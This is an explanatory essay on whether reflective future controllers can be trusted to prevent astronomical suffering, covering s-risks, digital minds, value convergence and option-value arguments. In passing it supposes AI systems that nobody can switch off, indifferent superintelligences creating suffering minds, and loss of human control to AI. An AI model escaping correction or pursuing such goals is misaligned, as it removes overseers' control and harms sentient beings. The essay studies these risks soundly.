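# Can careful future decision-makers be relied on to prevent the worst suffering? The evidence for and against value convergence

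## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The question is whether people today can rely on careful future decision-makers to prevent the worst suffering, which is a matter of both ethics and long-term forecasting. A civilisation that settled other planets or learned to build minds could hold far more beings than have ever lived on Earth, and some of them might live in misery. The people running it will probably know more than anyone does now, and may have had much longer to think about right and wrong, so one response is to leave the problem to them. Others reply that careful people may never be in charge, or may be in charge and still let the suffering happen.

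Suppose a civilisation can make digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, and puts billions of them to work running factories, writing software and serving as subjects in experiments. Their makers didn't intend them to suffer but did little to check whether they do, and the cheapest design happens to learn from something like pain. Would the people in charge find out, and would they pay for a better design if they did?

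This is speculation, though many specialists take it seriously. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people working in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone will have created one by 2050. Asked to assume that the first such mind is a machine-learning system built no later than 2040, respondents expected digital minds as a group to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Welfare capacity covers both good and bad experience. Respondents disagreed about which would prevail, though they leaned slightly towards good. The pessimists cited mistreatment, suffering during training and designers who neglect welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who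 already think digital minds are important, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Counting minds may also understate the stakes. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, report the argument that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours, because electronic circuits run much faster than nerve tissue. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds, and call for moral reflection before such minds exist.

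### Suffering on an astronomical scale

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far. Definitions vary slightly. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's. Factory farming falls short of that, even though the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020 (DiGiovanni, *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*). *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) instead requires the suffering to be significant relative to all the suffering we should expect in the future.

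An s-risk differs from an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humanity could die out without great suffering. It could also flourish while an s-risk came true. Althaus and Gloor give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There would be ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, but the unhappy ones would still outnumber the present human population by more than a million billion to one.

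Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Suffering is *incidental* when it is a by-product of something else that somebody wants. Those responsible may not care about it, or they may prefer a painless method in theory but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. Examples include the digital workers and simulations run for knowledge. An AI system might simulate great numbers of human minds to learn psychology or predict what a rival will do, and if simulated minds can feel, some of them could suffer terribly. Baumann also includes suffering that results from entertainment, citing gladiator fights and public executions as precedents.

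*Agential* suffering is suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. The motive may be sadism, hatred of another religion or ethnic group, or a belief that wrongdoers deserve to be hurt. It may also be strategic, as when one side in a conflict threatens to create suffering to make a compassionate opponent give way.

*Natural* suffering happens without any powerful agent causing it, as hunger, disease and predation among wild animals do now. It would be astronomical in scale if such life were common on many planets. Baumann finds this less worrying than the other two kinds, partly because nobody has observed alien life. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would count the resulting suffering as incidental, because human projects would have caused it. Natural suffering still matters when deciding whom to trust, because people with the power to relieve it might leave it alone.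 DiGiovanni compares this to the situation of wild animals on Earth.

### Who decides, and what they would do

The *controllers* of the future are the people, groups or machines whose values determine how most future resources are used. They might be a world government, a few companies, a dictator or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Indifferent controllers do not want suffering but accept it as a side effect. Malicious controllers want some beings to suffer, out of cruelty, hatred or a belief that those beings deserve it. Hope for the future tends to rest on more careful controllers, who engage in *reflection* and then act on what they conclude. Reflection means revising one's values through more knowledge, argument, experience and time.

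The question depends on how likely it is that reflective, morally careful controllers will decide, and on what they would do if they did. Let p be the chance that careful controllers decide, A the expected suffering if they do, and B the expected suffering if anyone else does. The total expected suffering is then pA + (1 − p)B. It helps to keep the two questions separate because the first is about p and the second is about A.

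If, for illustration, p is 0.9 and B is a thousand times A, careful controllers account for less than 1% of the expected suffering, even though they are in control in 90% of futures. Anyone trying to reduce the total would then worry mostly about who ends up in control. If B is only twice A, careful controllers account for about four fifths of the expected suffering, and their own conduct becomes the main concern. The formula ignores that care comes in degrees, but much of the disagreement is about these three quantities, and people who sound far apart on "trusting the future" may differ on only one of them.

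### How far future values might lie from present ones

Someone's *idealised preferences* are what they would want after reflection under good conditions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that people differ over what good conditions are. One person might want to become much cleverer and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion. Another might want to keep most of their present moral intuitions and only learn more facts, for instance about the nature of consciousness.

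Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences of future agents with the idealised preferences of people today, on a scale described in terms from geometry. They mean preferences about the world that a person would keep even if nothing in it affected them. For example, parents want their children to be happy, even if they would never hear how the children fared. These preferences matter a great deal for digital workers and other powerless beings, who cannot bargain for themselves and so depend on what the powerful want for them.

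At one end of the scale, future preferences are *parallel*, meaning that future agents want exactly what present people would want on reflection. For example, if present people would on reflection want digital workers to live free of pain, controllers with parallel preferences would want that too and would redesign the workers.

In the middle, preferences are *orthogonal*, meaning that future agents value things present people are neutral about, and are neutral about things present people value. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as people have none to paperclips.

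*Anti-parallel* preferences are the extreme case, in which future agents value exactly what present people would disvalue. Controllers with such preferences would want the digital workers to suffer and would spend resources to make them suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a small-scale example from war. One soldier may want the enemy dead in order to win, while a soldier consumed by hatred may want the enemy to suffer even when it brings no advantage.

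Orthogonal preferences can still do enormous damage. People who buy cheap meat do not want animals to suffer, but animals suffer as a result. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects that a generally intelligent paperclip maximiser would want scientists, robots and laboratory experiments, any of which might involve minds that suffer. Preferences can also clash in practice without being opposed in principle. A conservationist does not want the animals in a forest to suffer, and someone troubled by wild-animal suffering has nothing against ecosystems as such, but they may still disagree about whether to save the forest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such a clash leaves far more room for compromise than anti-parallel preferences would.

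The scale uses somebody's idealised preferences as its reference point. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that readers have less reason to be reassured by where future agents fall on it if they expect their own reflected values to be very different from other people's. That difficulty would disappear if reflection led everyone to the same values, however different the values they started with. This is called *value convergence*.

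### Moral truth, motivation and the weight of suffering

Agreement alone would not be enough, since people could agree on something dreadful, or agree on something good and do nothing about it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse therefore ask about convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating, or "WAM-convergence". "Accurate" and "motivating" each raise an old dispute in philosophy.

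The word "accurate" raises the question of what there is to be accurate about. *Moral realists* hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and *antirealists* deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat subjectivism as the main antirealist option, though academic philosophers often classify it as a weak form of realism. Under subjectivism, which outcome is better depends on what a person prefers, or would prefer after some process of idealisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that readers who find talk of moral facts confusing can instead predict whether humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same ethical views under the right conditions, or whether only beings with similar starting points, such as humans, would end up agreeing with one another.

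"Motivating" concerns whether moral belief moves people. *Internalists* hold that it does so by its nature, so anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong is, other things being equal, more averse to stealing. *Externalists* hold that a person can sincerely believe it and be no less inclined to steal. Giving to charity can look like evidence for either side. Some people dislike hearing about their duty to donate, perhaps because they suspect that believing in it would cost them money. Others accept the duty and still do not donate. Tomasik makes the externalist point by noting that plenty of brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat them anyway. He sees no reason why a superintelligent machine that discovered a moral truth would have to care about it.

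People also disagree about how much weight suffering should get relative to happiness. On a *symmetric view*, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. The best-known example is classical utilitarianism, on which people should maximise happiness minus suffering. On a *suffering-focused view*, preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. On some of the suffering-focused views DiGiovanni describes, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also brings about a much greater amount of good. On the strictest, the worst suffering has *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of happiness can make up for adding to it. Under a related principle, the *Asymmetry*, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating one with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral.

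Althaus and Gloor use the term "exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that, by a given person's values, counterbalances a given amount of suffering. They imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If the happy lives are as intensely good as the unhappy ones are bad, this future is overwhelmingly good at an exchange rate of one to one, and still very good for someone who thinks it takes a million happy lives to offset each unhappy one. It is bad only for someone whose rate exceeds ten billion to one, or who thinks no amount of happiness can offset the suffering. Two well-informed, sincere and kind controllers could therefore have such different exchange rates that one would create this future and the other would do anything to avoid it.

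### Four positions

Writers on the subject have taken roughly four positions, and some hold more than one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for trust. They expect future preferences to be closer to parallel than to anti-parallel, and they think far more people wish others well than wish them harm. Gloor, in an essay quoted in the forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, thinks careful and modest people would avert most bad futures if they were in control, and that the danger is that they never gain it. On this view, the option value argument, which favours keeping civilisation going so that wiser descendants can choose, helps least in the futures where it is most needed. Tomasik is wary even of futures that humans control, because the common urge to spread life and consciousness could also multiply suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought,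 doubt that reflection will bring most people to the same values, and place more hope in bargains that let groups with different values each get much of what they want.

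## The case for trust: most people want good things and few want suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz observe that technology has made it much easier to act on kind impulses. Someone who finds an injured stranger can now phone for an ambulance instead of carrying the stranger home and nursing them. Technology has also made harm easier, both for people who intend it, as with weapons of mass destruction, and for people who only tolerate it, as with factory farming. More powerful tools could make the future much better or much worse, so a great deal depends on what the people who will control them want.

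### Why opposite values are unlikely

Future agents who care about moral reflection should be better at it than people are now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect them to be more intelligent, have more time and know more philosophy. They may also have new evidence. For example, a machine that let them feel what a pig or a digital worker feels would help them judge how bad that life is. This is one reason Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future values to be closer to parallel than to anti-parallel, though they find the amount of overlap hard to estimate.

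Future agents may not care about reflection at all. Humans could lose control to an AI system with unrelated goals, or human values could drift at random, perhaps quickly if people come to live as digital minds without the brain structure that all humans now share. In these cases, the argument rests on how many different things an agent might value. If people today would, after reflection, want some class of beings to be free, future agents might well ignore those beings, but it would be a strange coincidence if they specifically wanted them to be unfree.

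This reasoning is convincing for arbitrary values, such as those of a badly designed machine. It is less convincing for our descendants, because human values already include some that are close to anti-parallel, such as a soldier's hatred of the enemy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond that most people, other things being equal, would prefer all humans and animals to be happy, and that far fewer have any general wish for them to suffer. Societies have laws against hurting (some) others but no comparable laws against helping them. If 5% of a population wanted to hurt some powerless group and 95% objected, fewer than 5% would probably do it, because the majority would make it illegal.

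Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance between good and bad wishes is hard to quantify, but suggest comparing how much money people spend on each. Some state budgets exist to help others, while the nearest thing to a budget for harming others is part of military spending. In a separate calculation, they guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on the opposite ones.

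Majorities seem better at stopping cruelty than neglect. The example of the law works because 95% of people actively object, but few people object that actively to cheap meat, and factory farming is legal almost everywhere.

### How far a little concern could go

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are not very worried about the powerful, who can look after themselves and have good reasons to cooperate even with rivals they don't care about. They worry more about powerless beings, such as farmed animals and digital workers, who might be far more numerous. If the powerful are indifferent to these beings, the outcome depends on how good or bad such lives are by default.

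Brauner and Grosse-Holz, crediting Carl Shulman, give evolutionary reasons why animals' default welfare may be bad. Animals flee pain and prolong pleasure, so painful events tend to be shorter and must be more intense for an animal to learn as much from them. A deadly injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single meal could increase it. Pleasure also wears off, because an animal that never tired of eating would have left fewer descendants than one that did. Designers of digital minds don't have to work under these pressures, so a digital mind's default welfare could be better or worse than an animal's.

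Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even slight concern about suffering could make a big difference. A designer who slightly prefers happy workers will choose them if they cost about the same as miserable ones. Happy workers might cost much more if suffering were very useful for the work. Even then, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think designers could remove most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

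They give no evidence for that estimate, and much of the case for trust depends on it. Removing most of the suffering also might not be enough. If a civilisation had a trillion digital workers in agony and spared 99% of them, ten billion would still be in agony, more than the number of people alive today.

Some future agents may also create minds purely for the experiences those minds would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a mind designed for bliss could produce several orders of magnitude more happiness per unit of energy than a mind designed for work. They note that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, that only part of this supports conscious experience, and that only a fraction of that part goes into the most intense experiences.

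Suppose sentient workers use 99% of resources and blissful minds use 1%, and that each unit of resources spent on blissful minds adds a thousand times as much welfare as a unit spent on workers could subtract. The blissful minds would then add about ten times as much welfare as the workers subtracted, even if the workers' lives were as bad as ordinary work allows. Someone could build minds for agony just as efficiently, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more resources to go into bliss.

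The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He contrasts two ways a good future might come about. In one, people pursue their own interests, bargain with each other and end up with a world that is pleasant to live in. In the other, altruists deliberately use their influence to make the world good. Christiano suspects that altruism would account for most of the future's value even if altruists controlled only 1% of the resources.

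Christiano argues that self-interest leaves too much undone. Self-interested people have little reason to create large numbers of new people, and he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. They also have little reason to make sure that each new generation can be happy. Christiano sees no law of nature that makes productive minds happy, so a future population might crave survival and feel no joy, and self-interest would not lead them to change that.

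If productive minds need not be happy, they could also be miserable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on self-interest to prevent suffering. Christiano's argument, like that of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is about whether the good in the future will outweigh the bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say their optimism depends on the good futures containing more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, not on most futures being good. They think this makes space colonisation worthwhile on most moral views concerned with welfare, though not on strongly suffering-focused ones. Someone who holds one of those suffering-focused views could accept every step of the argument and still expect an enormous amount of suffering.

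### Whether altruists will have the influence

Christiano expects altruism to have more influence in the future than it does now, partly because he thinks competition favours patient people, who care about distant outcomes. He also thinks well of people's wishes for the distant future. In his view, people tend to become more public-spirited when they think about the question, and few want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. Even those who care mainly about their own nation want some group of people to flourish. Christiano guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He concedes that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

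Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that fanatics care about the distant future too. Nazis and religious extremists have had detailed plans for it. Crawford models the spread of values with an equation from evolutionary game theory in which a group's share grows whenever its ideas spread faster than average. In one run, altruists with a long-term outlook start at 1% of the population and fanatics at 0.2%, while everyone else cares mainly about the near term. The altruists' values spread 1.5 times as fast as the majority's, and the fanatics' values 1.8 times as fast. The altruists climb to just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics overtake them.

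Crawford chose these rates for illustration and thinks it rather implausible that any fanatical group would keep such a lead indefinitely. The model still shows that patience alone is not enough for Christiano's conclusion, since altruists also have to spread their values faster than other patient people. Crawford adds that conscientious altruists may hesitate to take drastic steps because they worry about being wrong, a worry fanatics seldom have.

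### Lazy rather than evil

Ben West's version of the case for trust depends on fewer altruists. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West describes a lunch in 2014 with someone who persuaded him to give up his pessimism. He had been looking at farmed animals, whose lives technology kept making worse, and he saw no reason to expect the trend to stop. Chickens once had to spend some time outdoors to avoid vitamin D deficiency, but after scientists learned to synthesise vitamins, farmers could keep the birds inside all their lives. Antibiotics let farmers pack them more tightly.

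His companion replied that farmers and shoppers don't want chickens to suffer. They are lazy, in the sense that they get what they want in the easiest way, and the easiest way to get meat at present happens to be cruel. With better technology, it may be easier to grow meat without an animal that can feel anything. Trucks have already replaced mules on farms, and robots could replace enslaved workers on cocoa plantations, because neither ploughing nor harvesting seems to require consciousness. People will also make a small effort to avoid causing suffering. Some shoppers pay extra for slave-free chocolate, and West knows of no group that pays extra for chocolate made with slave labour. As technology improves, the effort needed should fall below what most people will make.

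West's argument fits mules much better than chickens. Replacing working animals with machines ended their suffering, but for most of a century the cheapest improvements in chicken farming made the birds' lives worse. The argument depends on the cheapest method eventually being painless, and it doesn't address how long that takes or how many animals suffer in the meantime. The word "lazy" may also be too kind. One commenter on West's post pointed out that farmers went to some trouble to rebuild their chicken houses so that each bird had less space, and suggested "greedy" instead.

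Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whose views are otherwise close to West's, are cautious about cultured meat. They say that it is technically very hard and that few people are working on it, and they doubt that all consumers would switch. West also imagines that the movement against genetically modified crops might come to oppose cultured meat.

Digital labour is a harder test. Commenters came up with several cases in which the easiest solution might involve suffering:

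- A player who wants a realistic historical game might fill it with conscious characters.
- Owners might find pain useful for motivating or punishing digital workers.
- Researchers might experiment on digital minds.
- Engineers might first reach human-level AI by copying human brains, which would make the workers conscious from the start.

The commenter who raised brain copying thought engineers could presumably remove the suffering. Another suspected that suffering might be closely connected to learning. West replied that this would surprise him, but agreed that if it were true, the claim that efficient solutions don't involve suffering would be much less clear.

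That concession makes the argument depend on an unsolved problem in the science of consciousness. If pain is an accident of evolution, the cheapest digital worker may feel nothing, and West is probably right about digital labour. But if something like pain is an efficient way to make a mind learn or avoid damage, competition between firms will tend to produce minds that suffer. People's willingness to pay a little extra would still help, but only if they knew the workers were suffering. A caged chicken looks distressed, but a digital worker might show no sign of suffering, or its makers might have trained it to seem content.

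Commenters also questioned whether less suffering means a good future. The proportion of beings who suffer might fall while the number who suffer rose, if the population grew fast enough. West accepted this and changed the wording to "less net suffering". Another commenter asked whether steady improvement must lead to a good future. West had assumed it would, given enough time, but he acknowledged that improvement might level off while things were still bad.

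In another exchange, a commenter put the chance of a future with values very alien to ours at perhaps 80%, and the chance that such a future would be bad overall at about half, implying at least a 40% chance of a bad future. West had argued that alien futures might average out near neutral, so that any chance of a future with human-like values would make the future good in expectation. These claims are compatible, because the future can be good in expectation and still have a 40% chance of going badly. That chance matters to anyone trying to prevent the worst suffering.

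### MacAskill's asymmetry

MacAskill makes a more general version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He claims that people sometimes do good things simply because they are good, but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. Most atrocities have been a means to some other goal or a side effect of pursuing it. Even sadists may have been trying to keep power or show off their status. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill says it is easy to imagine people surviving the coming dangers, deliberating for a long time and setting out to build the best world they can, but much harder to believe that everyone would get together and decide to build the worst one.

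Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people's motives are lopsided in this way but deny that it justifies optimism. They argue that we learn little about the likelier futures in between by comparing the best possible future with the worst, and that a moderately bad future could be the likeliest of all. They also argue that harm is much easier to cause than benefit. Almost anyone with a car could kill a crowd of people today, but almost nobody could save as many. Humans have built weapons that could kill billions but nothing that could do comparable good. Since people favour themselves and those close to them, they are likely to do great harm to others for small benefits, or by mistake.

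Most of these examples, however, are about destruction. A car driven into a crowd or a nuclear war ends lives, while the worst suffering would require keeping vast numbers of beings alive and in misery for centuries. Someone would have to feed them or supply them with power, and would do so only if there were something to gain. Persson and Savulescu's point about harm as a means or side effect is therefore more worrying here than their point about accidents. Animal farming causes suffering in this way, and so would an economy run on digital workers in pain.

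MacAskill partly answers this in the interview by distinguishing beings who can plan and control their circumstances from beings who can feel but have no such control. Human life has improved greatly since the Industrial Revolution because people want good lives and have become better at getting them. Animals in factory farms can't improve their own lives in this way. MacAskill thinks it unlikely that the distant future will contain very large numbers of powerless beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the powerless may greatly outnumber the powerful, if digital minds can feel and people come to see their welfare as important. Few disagreements among the optimists seem to matter more for how much suffering there will be.

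MacAskill also concedes in the book that the worst possible world would be worse than the best would be good, because the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones. In the interview, he says that both historical and theoretical arguments about the value of the future are pretty weak evidence, but a few minutes later he calls the theoretical argument from motives very powerful.

### Will abundance make people generous?

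If people are mildly altruistic, getting much richer might lead them to help others more, because selfish wants tend to become satisfied. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a twentieth adds hardly anything, but saving a thousandth child from malaria matters as much as saving the first. Once people are rich enough, they should get more satisfaction from helping others than from buying more for themselves.

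A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(c) + g/1,000,000, where c is the dollars they spend on themselves in a year and g is the dollars they give away. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while an extra dollar given away always adds one millionth. They therefore spend the first $1 million on themselves and give away the rest. With an income of $500,000 they give nothing, and with an income of $100 million they give away 99%, although their values are the same.

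In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse check this prediction against today's billionaires. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% real return would earn them $800 billion a year. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that within rich countries, the share of income people give to charity hardly rises with wealth and may even fall.

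They treat this as weak evidence, which seems right. A billionaire who plans to give away a fortune late in life would look stingy by this measure. Future decision-makers might also be millions of times richer than people today, and perhaps even billionaires are not yet rich enough to run out of things to buy.

The greater difficulty is that some selfish wants may have no limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or who wants as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves or compete to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. In the model above, replacing ln(c) with c/500,000 stops all giving, because a dollar spent on oneself is then always worth twice as much as a dollar given away. Ideological wants can also grow without limit, and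 a rich zealot might spend a fortune spreading a mistaken creed. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that abundance will probably raise the share of resources spent on altruism, but they don't expect most resources to be spent on it, or altruists to agree on how to use them.

A small share might still prevent a lot of suffering, if doing so takes as few resources as Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope. But a stranger's generosity doesn't by itself help digital workers who belong to somebody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that self-interested people might create digital servants with bad lives if they benefited from doing so. To prevent that, the owners would have to care about their servants, or other people would have to pay or force the owners to treat them better.

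## The view that careful controllers are safe but the danger lies with others

The option value argument mentioned earlier can give even someone who doubts the optimists a reason to keep civilisation going. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open for someone who may choose better later, and extinction would permanently take that choice from our descendants.

An invented example shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a person thinks a long future in space has a 70% chance of being worth −100 and a 30% chance of being worth +100, while extinction is worth 0. Committing to the long future now has an expected value of −40, so extinction looks better. But if descendants will learn whether that future would be good and go ahead only if it would, the expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30. In that case, even someone who expects the future to be bad should want humanity to survive long enough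 to check.

The descendants would have several options. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, a master's thesis in philosophy, quotes MacAskill's remark that a surviving humanity could always let itself go extinct later or, more realistically, reduce its population. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the milder choice of not settling space. Lukas Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, adds the option of settling it only in an extremely careful and controlled way. He reports that some people find the argument for keeping such choices open very strong, and think that even a 1–20% credence in views that prize a vast, happy future is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

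### What descendants would need

Brauner and Grosse-Holz take the argument seriously. People today find many of their ancestors' moral views disgusting, although the ancestors thought them obviously right, so today's views probably contain mistakes too. Descendants also wouldn't have to share all of a person's values to serve those values better than the person could. If someone cares about only one thing, and descendants care equally about that and two others, the descendants might still produce more of it because they know so much more.

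Our descendants would need four things, all together, to give up settling space for moral reasons. Their values would have to be good enough for them to see vast suffering as a reason to stop. They would need the judgement to predict what the settlements would be like, including whether digital workers there would feel pain. They would have to be unselfish enough to act on that prediction even if they could make a great deal of money by ignoring it. They would also need enough coordination to make everyone comply, because a single group could begin settlement by launching its own ships.

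Brauner and Grosse-Holz think descendants must pass a threshold, perhaps a high one, on all four conditions, and that a little progress adds nothing. A kind and well-informed civilisation that can't restrain one determined company will still get the settlements. If each condition had, say, a 70% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, all four would be met only 24% of the time. The conditions probably go together to some extent, since wise societies may also be better at coordinating, but the chance of meeting all four can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one.

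Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to be better informed and better coordinated. They are less sure about our descendants' values and unselfishness, but still think these would be good enough in a fair share of possible futures.

### Why the choice is missing where it is needed

Futures in which people are able and willing to forgo space settlement tend to be the ones that were already going well. People who would forgo it on moral grounds would probably settle space fairly decently if they did go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious controllers, such as an AI system with goals unrelated to ours, who would make a worse decision than people could make today. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* raises the question of why a world would be so terrible if its inhabitants were able and willing to stop.

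Rozendal makes the same point by separating ability from motivation. Option value exists only if a future humanity is both able and willing to change course. But a humanity wise enough to notice that its future looked bad, and coordinated enough to act, would seldom have a bad future to escape from. The futures people worry about combine great power with too little wisdom or coordination. Different groups might also divide up the future's resources, a possibility raised in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. Careful people might then run most of the settlements and still be unable to stop what happened in the rest.

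Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. They imagine being equally unsure whether reflection would lead them to a view focused on preventing bad things or to a more balanced one, and whether good or indifferent controllers will run the future. The table gives the value of settling space in each case.

| View reached on reflection | Indifferent controllers | Good controllers |
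|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

Good controllers would reach the same view on reflection, so in the top right-hand case they would stay at home, changing −10 to 0. Nothing else in the table changes, and each case has a 25% chance, so the option is worth 2.5. If indifferent controllers could also be relied on to stop whenever the result was bad, it would be worth 28.75, more than eleven times as much.

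Gloor objects to the advice, drawn from this argument, to prevent extinction now and leave both moral philosophy and s-risks to later generations. If suffering-focused ethics turned out to be right, humanity would then act on it only in the situation where it was least needed. He says nobody's main worry is careful, well-meaning thinkers. He expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return and leave compassionate people without control, which later generations may be too late to prevent.

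### How much the others matter

Even if careful people will probably be in charge, most of the expected suffering can come from futures that other people control, as the earlier formula showed. Suppose, in another invented case, that careful controllers run 90% of futures, with 1 unit of suffering in each, and others run the remaining 10%, with 100 units in each. The expected total is 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 units, and about 92% of it comes from the futures run by others.

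If the careful controllers prevented all the suffering in their own futures, they would remove 0.9 units, about 8% of the total. Halving the others' chance of gaining control, from 10% to 5%, would cut the total by about 45%, to 5.95 units.

The conclusion depends on the hundredfold gap. If the others have a 10% chance of control, they account for most of the expected suffering only if their futures contain more than nine times as much as those of careful controllers. Gloor gives a reason to expect a large gap, at least where AI is the controller. A superintelligent AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. A compassionate one might still run simulations or use robots that can feel, but it would run fewer or coarser simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots. That makes a large gap plausible, though nobody can measure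 it. The gap would shrink if reflective humans turned out to have horrifying values, as one commenter on the forum post fears.

Gloor also seems far less hopeful than the 90% in the example suggests. He guesses that, if space settlement happens, a future close to the best possible is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness, though his first impression was closer to 100 times. This estimate concerns outcomes rather than who is in control, but he says long and careful reflection does not even seem to him the most likely path. He lists developments that might persuade him to raise the chance of some kind of utopia to as much as 10%, including many countries banning factory farming within a couple of decades and a major research jurisdiction outlawing or tightly regulating some AI algorithms for fear of creating sentient minds.

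It also matters who counts as careful. Gloor describes controllers who are philosophically sophisticated, altruistic, modest and willing to change course. Many well-meaning people would fall short. In one of his examples, the builders of a powerful AI give it a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, which they would have come to care about if they had thought for longer. If these builders count as careful, careful controllers are not so safe, but if their mistake makes them "others", the claim that careful controllers are safe starts to become true by definition. The position is most useful when it specifies in advance what kind of person or institution counts as careful.

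### Putting a number on the option

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modeled the option's value. They measured the value of the future in arbitrary units and assumed a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9. The option value came to 0.07.

An interval centred on zero implies that good and bad futures are about equally likely and equally extreme. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count only one option, which is not settling space for moral reasons. If the possible values follow a bell curve, the interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.55, and descendants who cancelled every bad future would add about 0.22. The imperfect option would then be worth roughly a third of a perfect one.

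That moves an expected value of zero slightly above zero, which is enough to matter to someone who is exactly undecided. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the option value "fairly moderate" and stress how uncertain it is. But the figure is about the overall value of the future, so it doesn't imply that descendants would prevent a third of the suffering. If a few possible futures were far worse than the rest, they could contain most of the suffering, and they are the futures in which descendants are least likely to stop.

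### What is left of the argument

Gloor thinks option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. His first reason is that some risk of vast suffering would remain even after long reflection, so having careful people around would still help reduce it.

He also expects descendants to know things that could change the overall assessment. He worries mostly about suffering that a spacefaring civilisation would cause. But future work on infinite ethics (which deals with infinite amounts of value) or anthropics (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence) might show that failing to relieve suffering elsewhere is the larger risk, and an extinct civilisation could not relieve any.

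His remaining reason is that what people come to value is correlated with how good the future is by those values. People who are now unsure whether creating happiness matters a great deal might find the future only moderately promising. But if most people came to think, after long reflection, that it does matter a great deal, they would presumably put more effort into creating happiness, and the future would be better by the standards of that view than it looks now.

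The case for waiting is strongest for people whose uncertainty about the future is mainly about ethics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz contrast two people. One trusts future agents to be altruistic but doesn't know whether a suffering-focused view is correct. Waiting has a lot of option value for this person, because descendants can settle the moral question and act on the answer. The other fears that future agents won't be altruistic, and gains nothing by deferring to them.

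Rozendal points out that if a small group of altruists could end a terrible civilisation, a small group of ambitious people could also misuse that choice to end a wonderful one.

None of this counts against keeping options open in other ways. The forum post disputes only the use of option value as a reason to prevent extinction, though a commenter complained that its title could suggest otherwise. The same reasoning also favours preventing a loss of control to an indifferent AI, which would be as hard to undo as extinction. Gloor recommends AI systems that people can still correct after switching them on. He also suggests first building a limited AI that makes the world more stable without trying to capture human values in full, giving everyone more time to think.

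### Why none of these writers wants more extinction risk

None of these writers argues for making extinction more likely, although suffering-focused people might seem to have reason to welcome it if nobody will stop the worst futures. The forum post explicitly rejects trying to bring it about and calls for more effort to make the future better if humanity survives.

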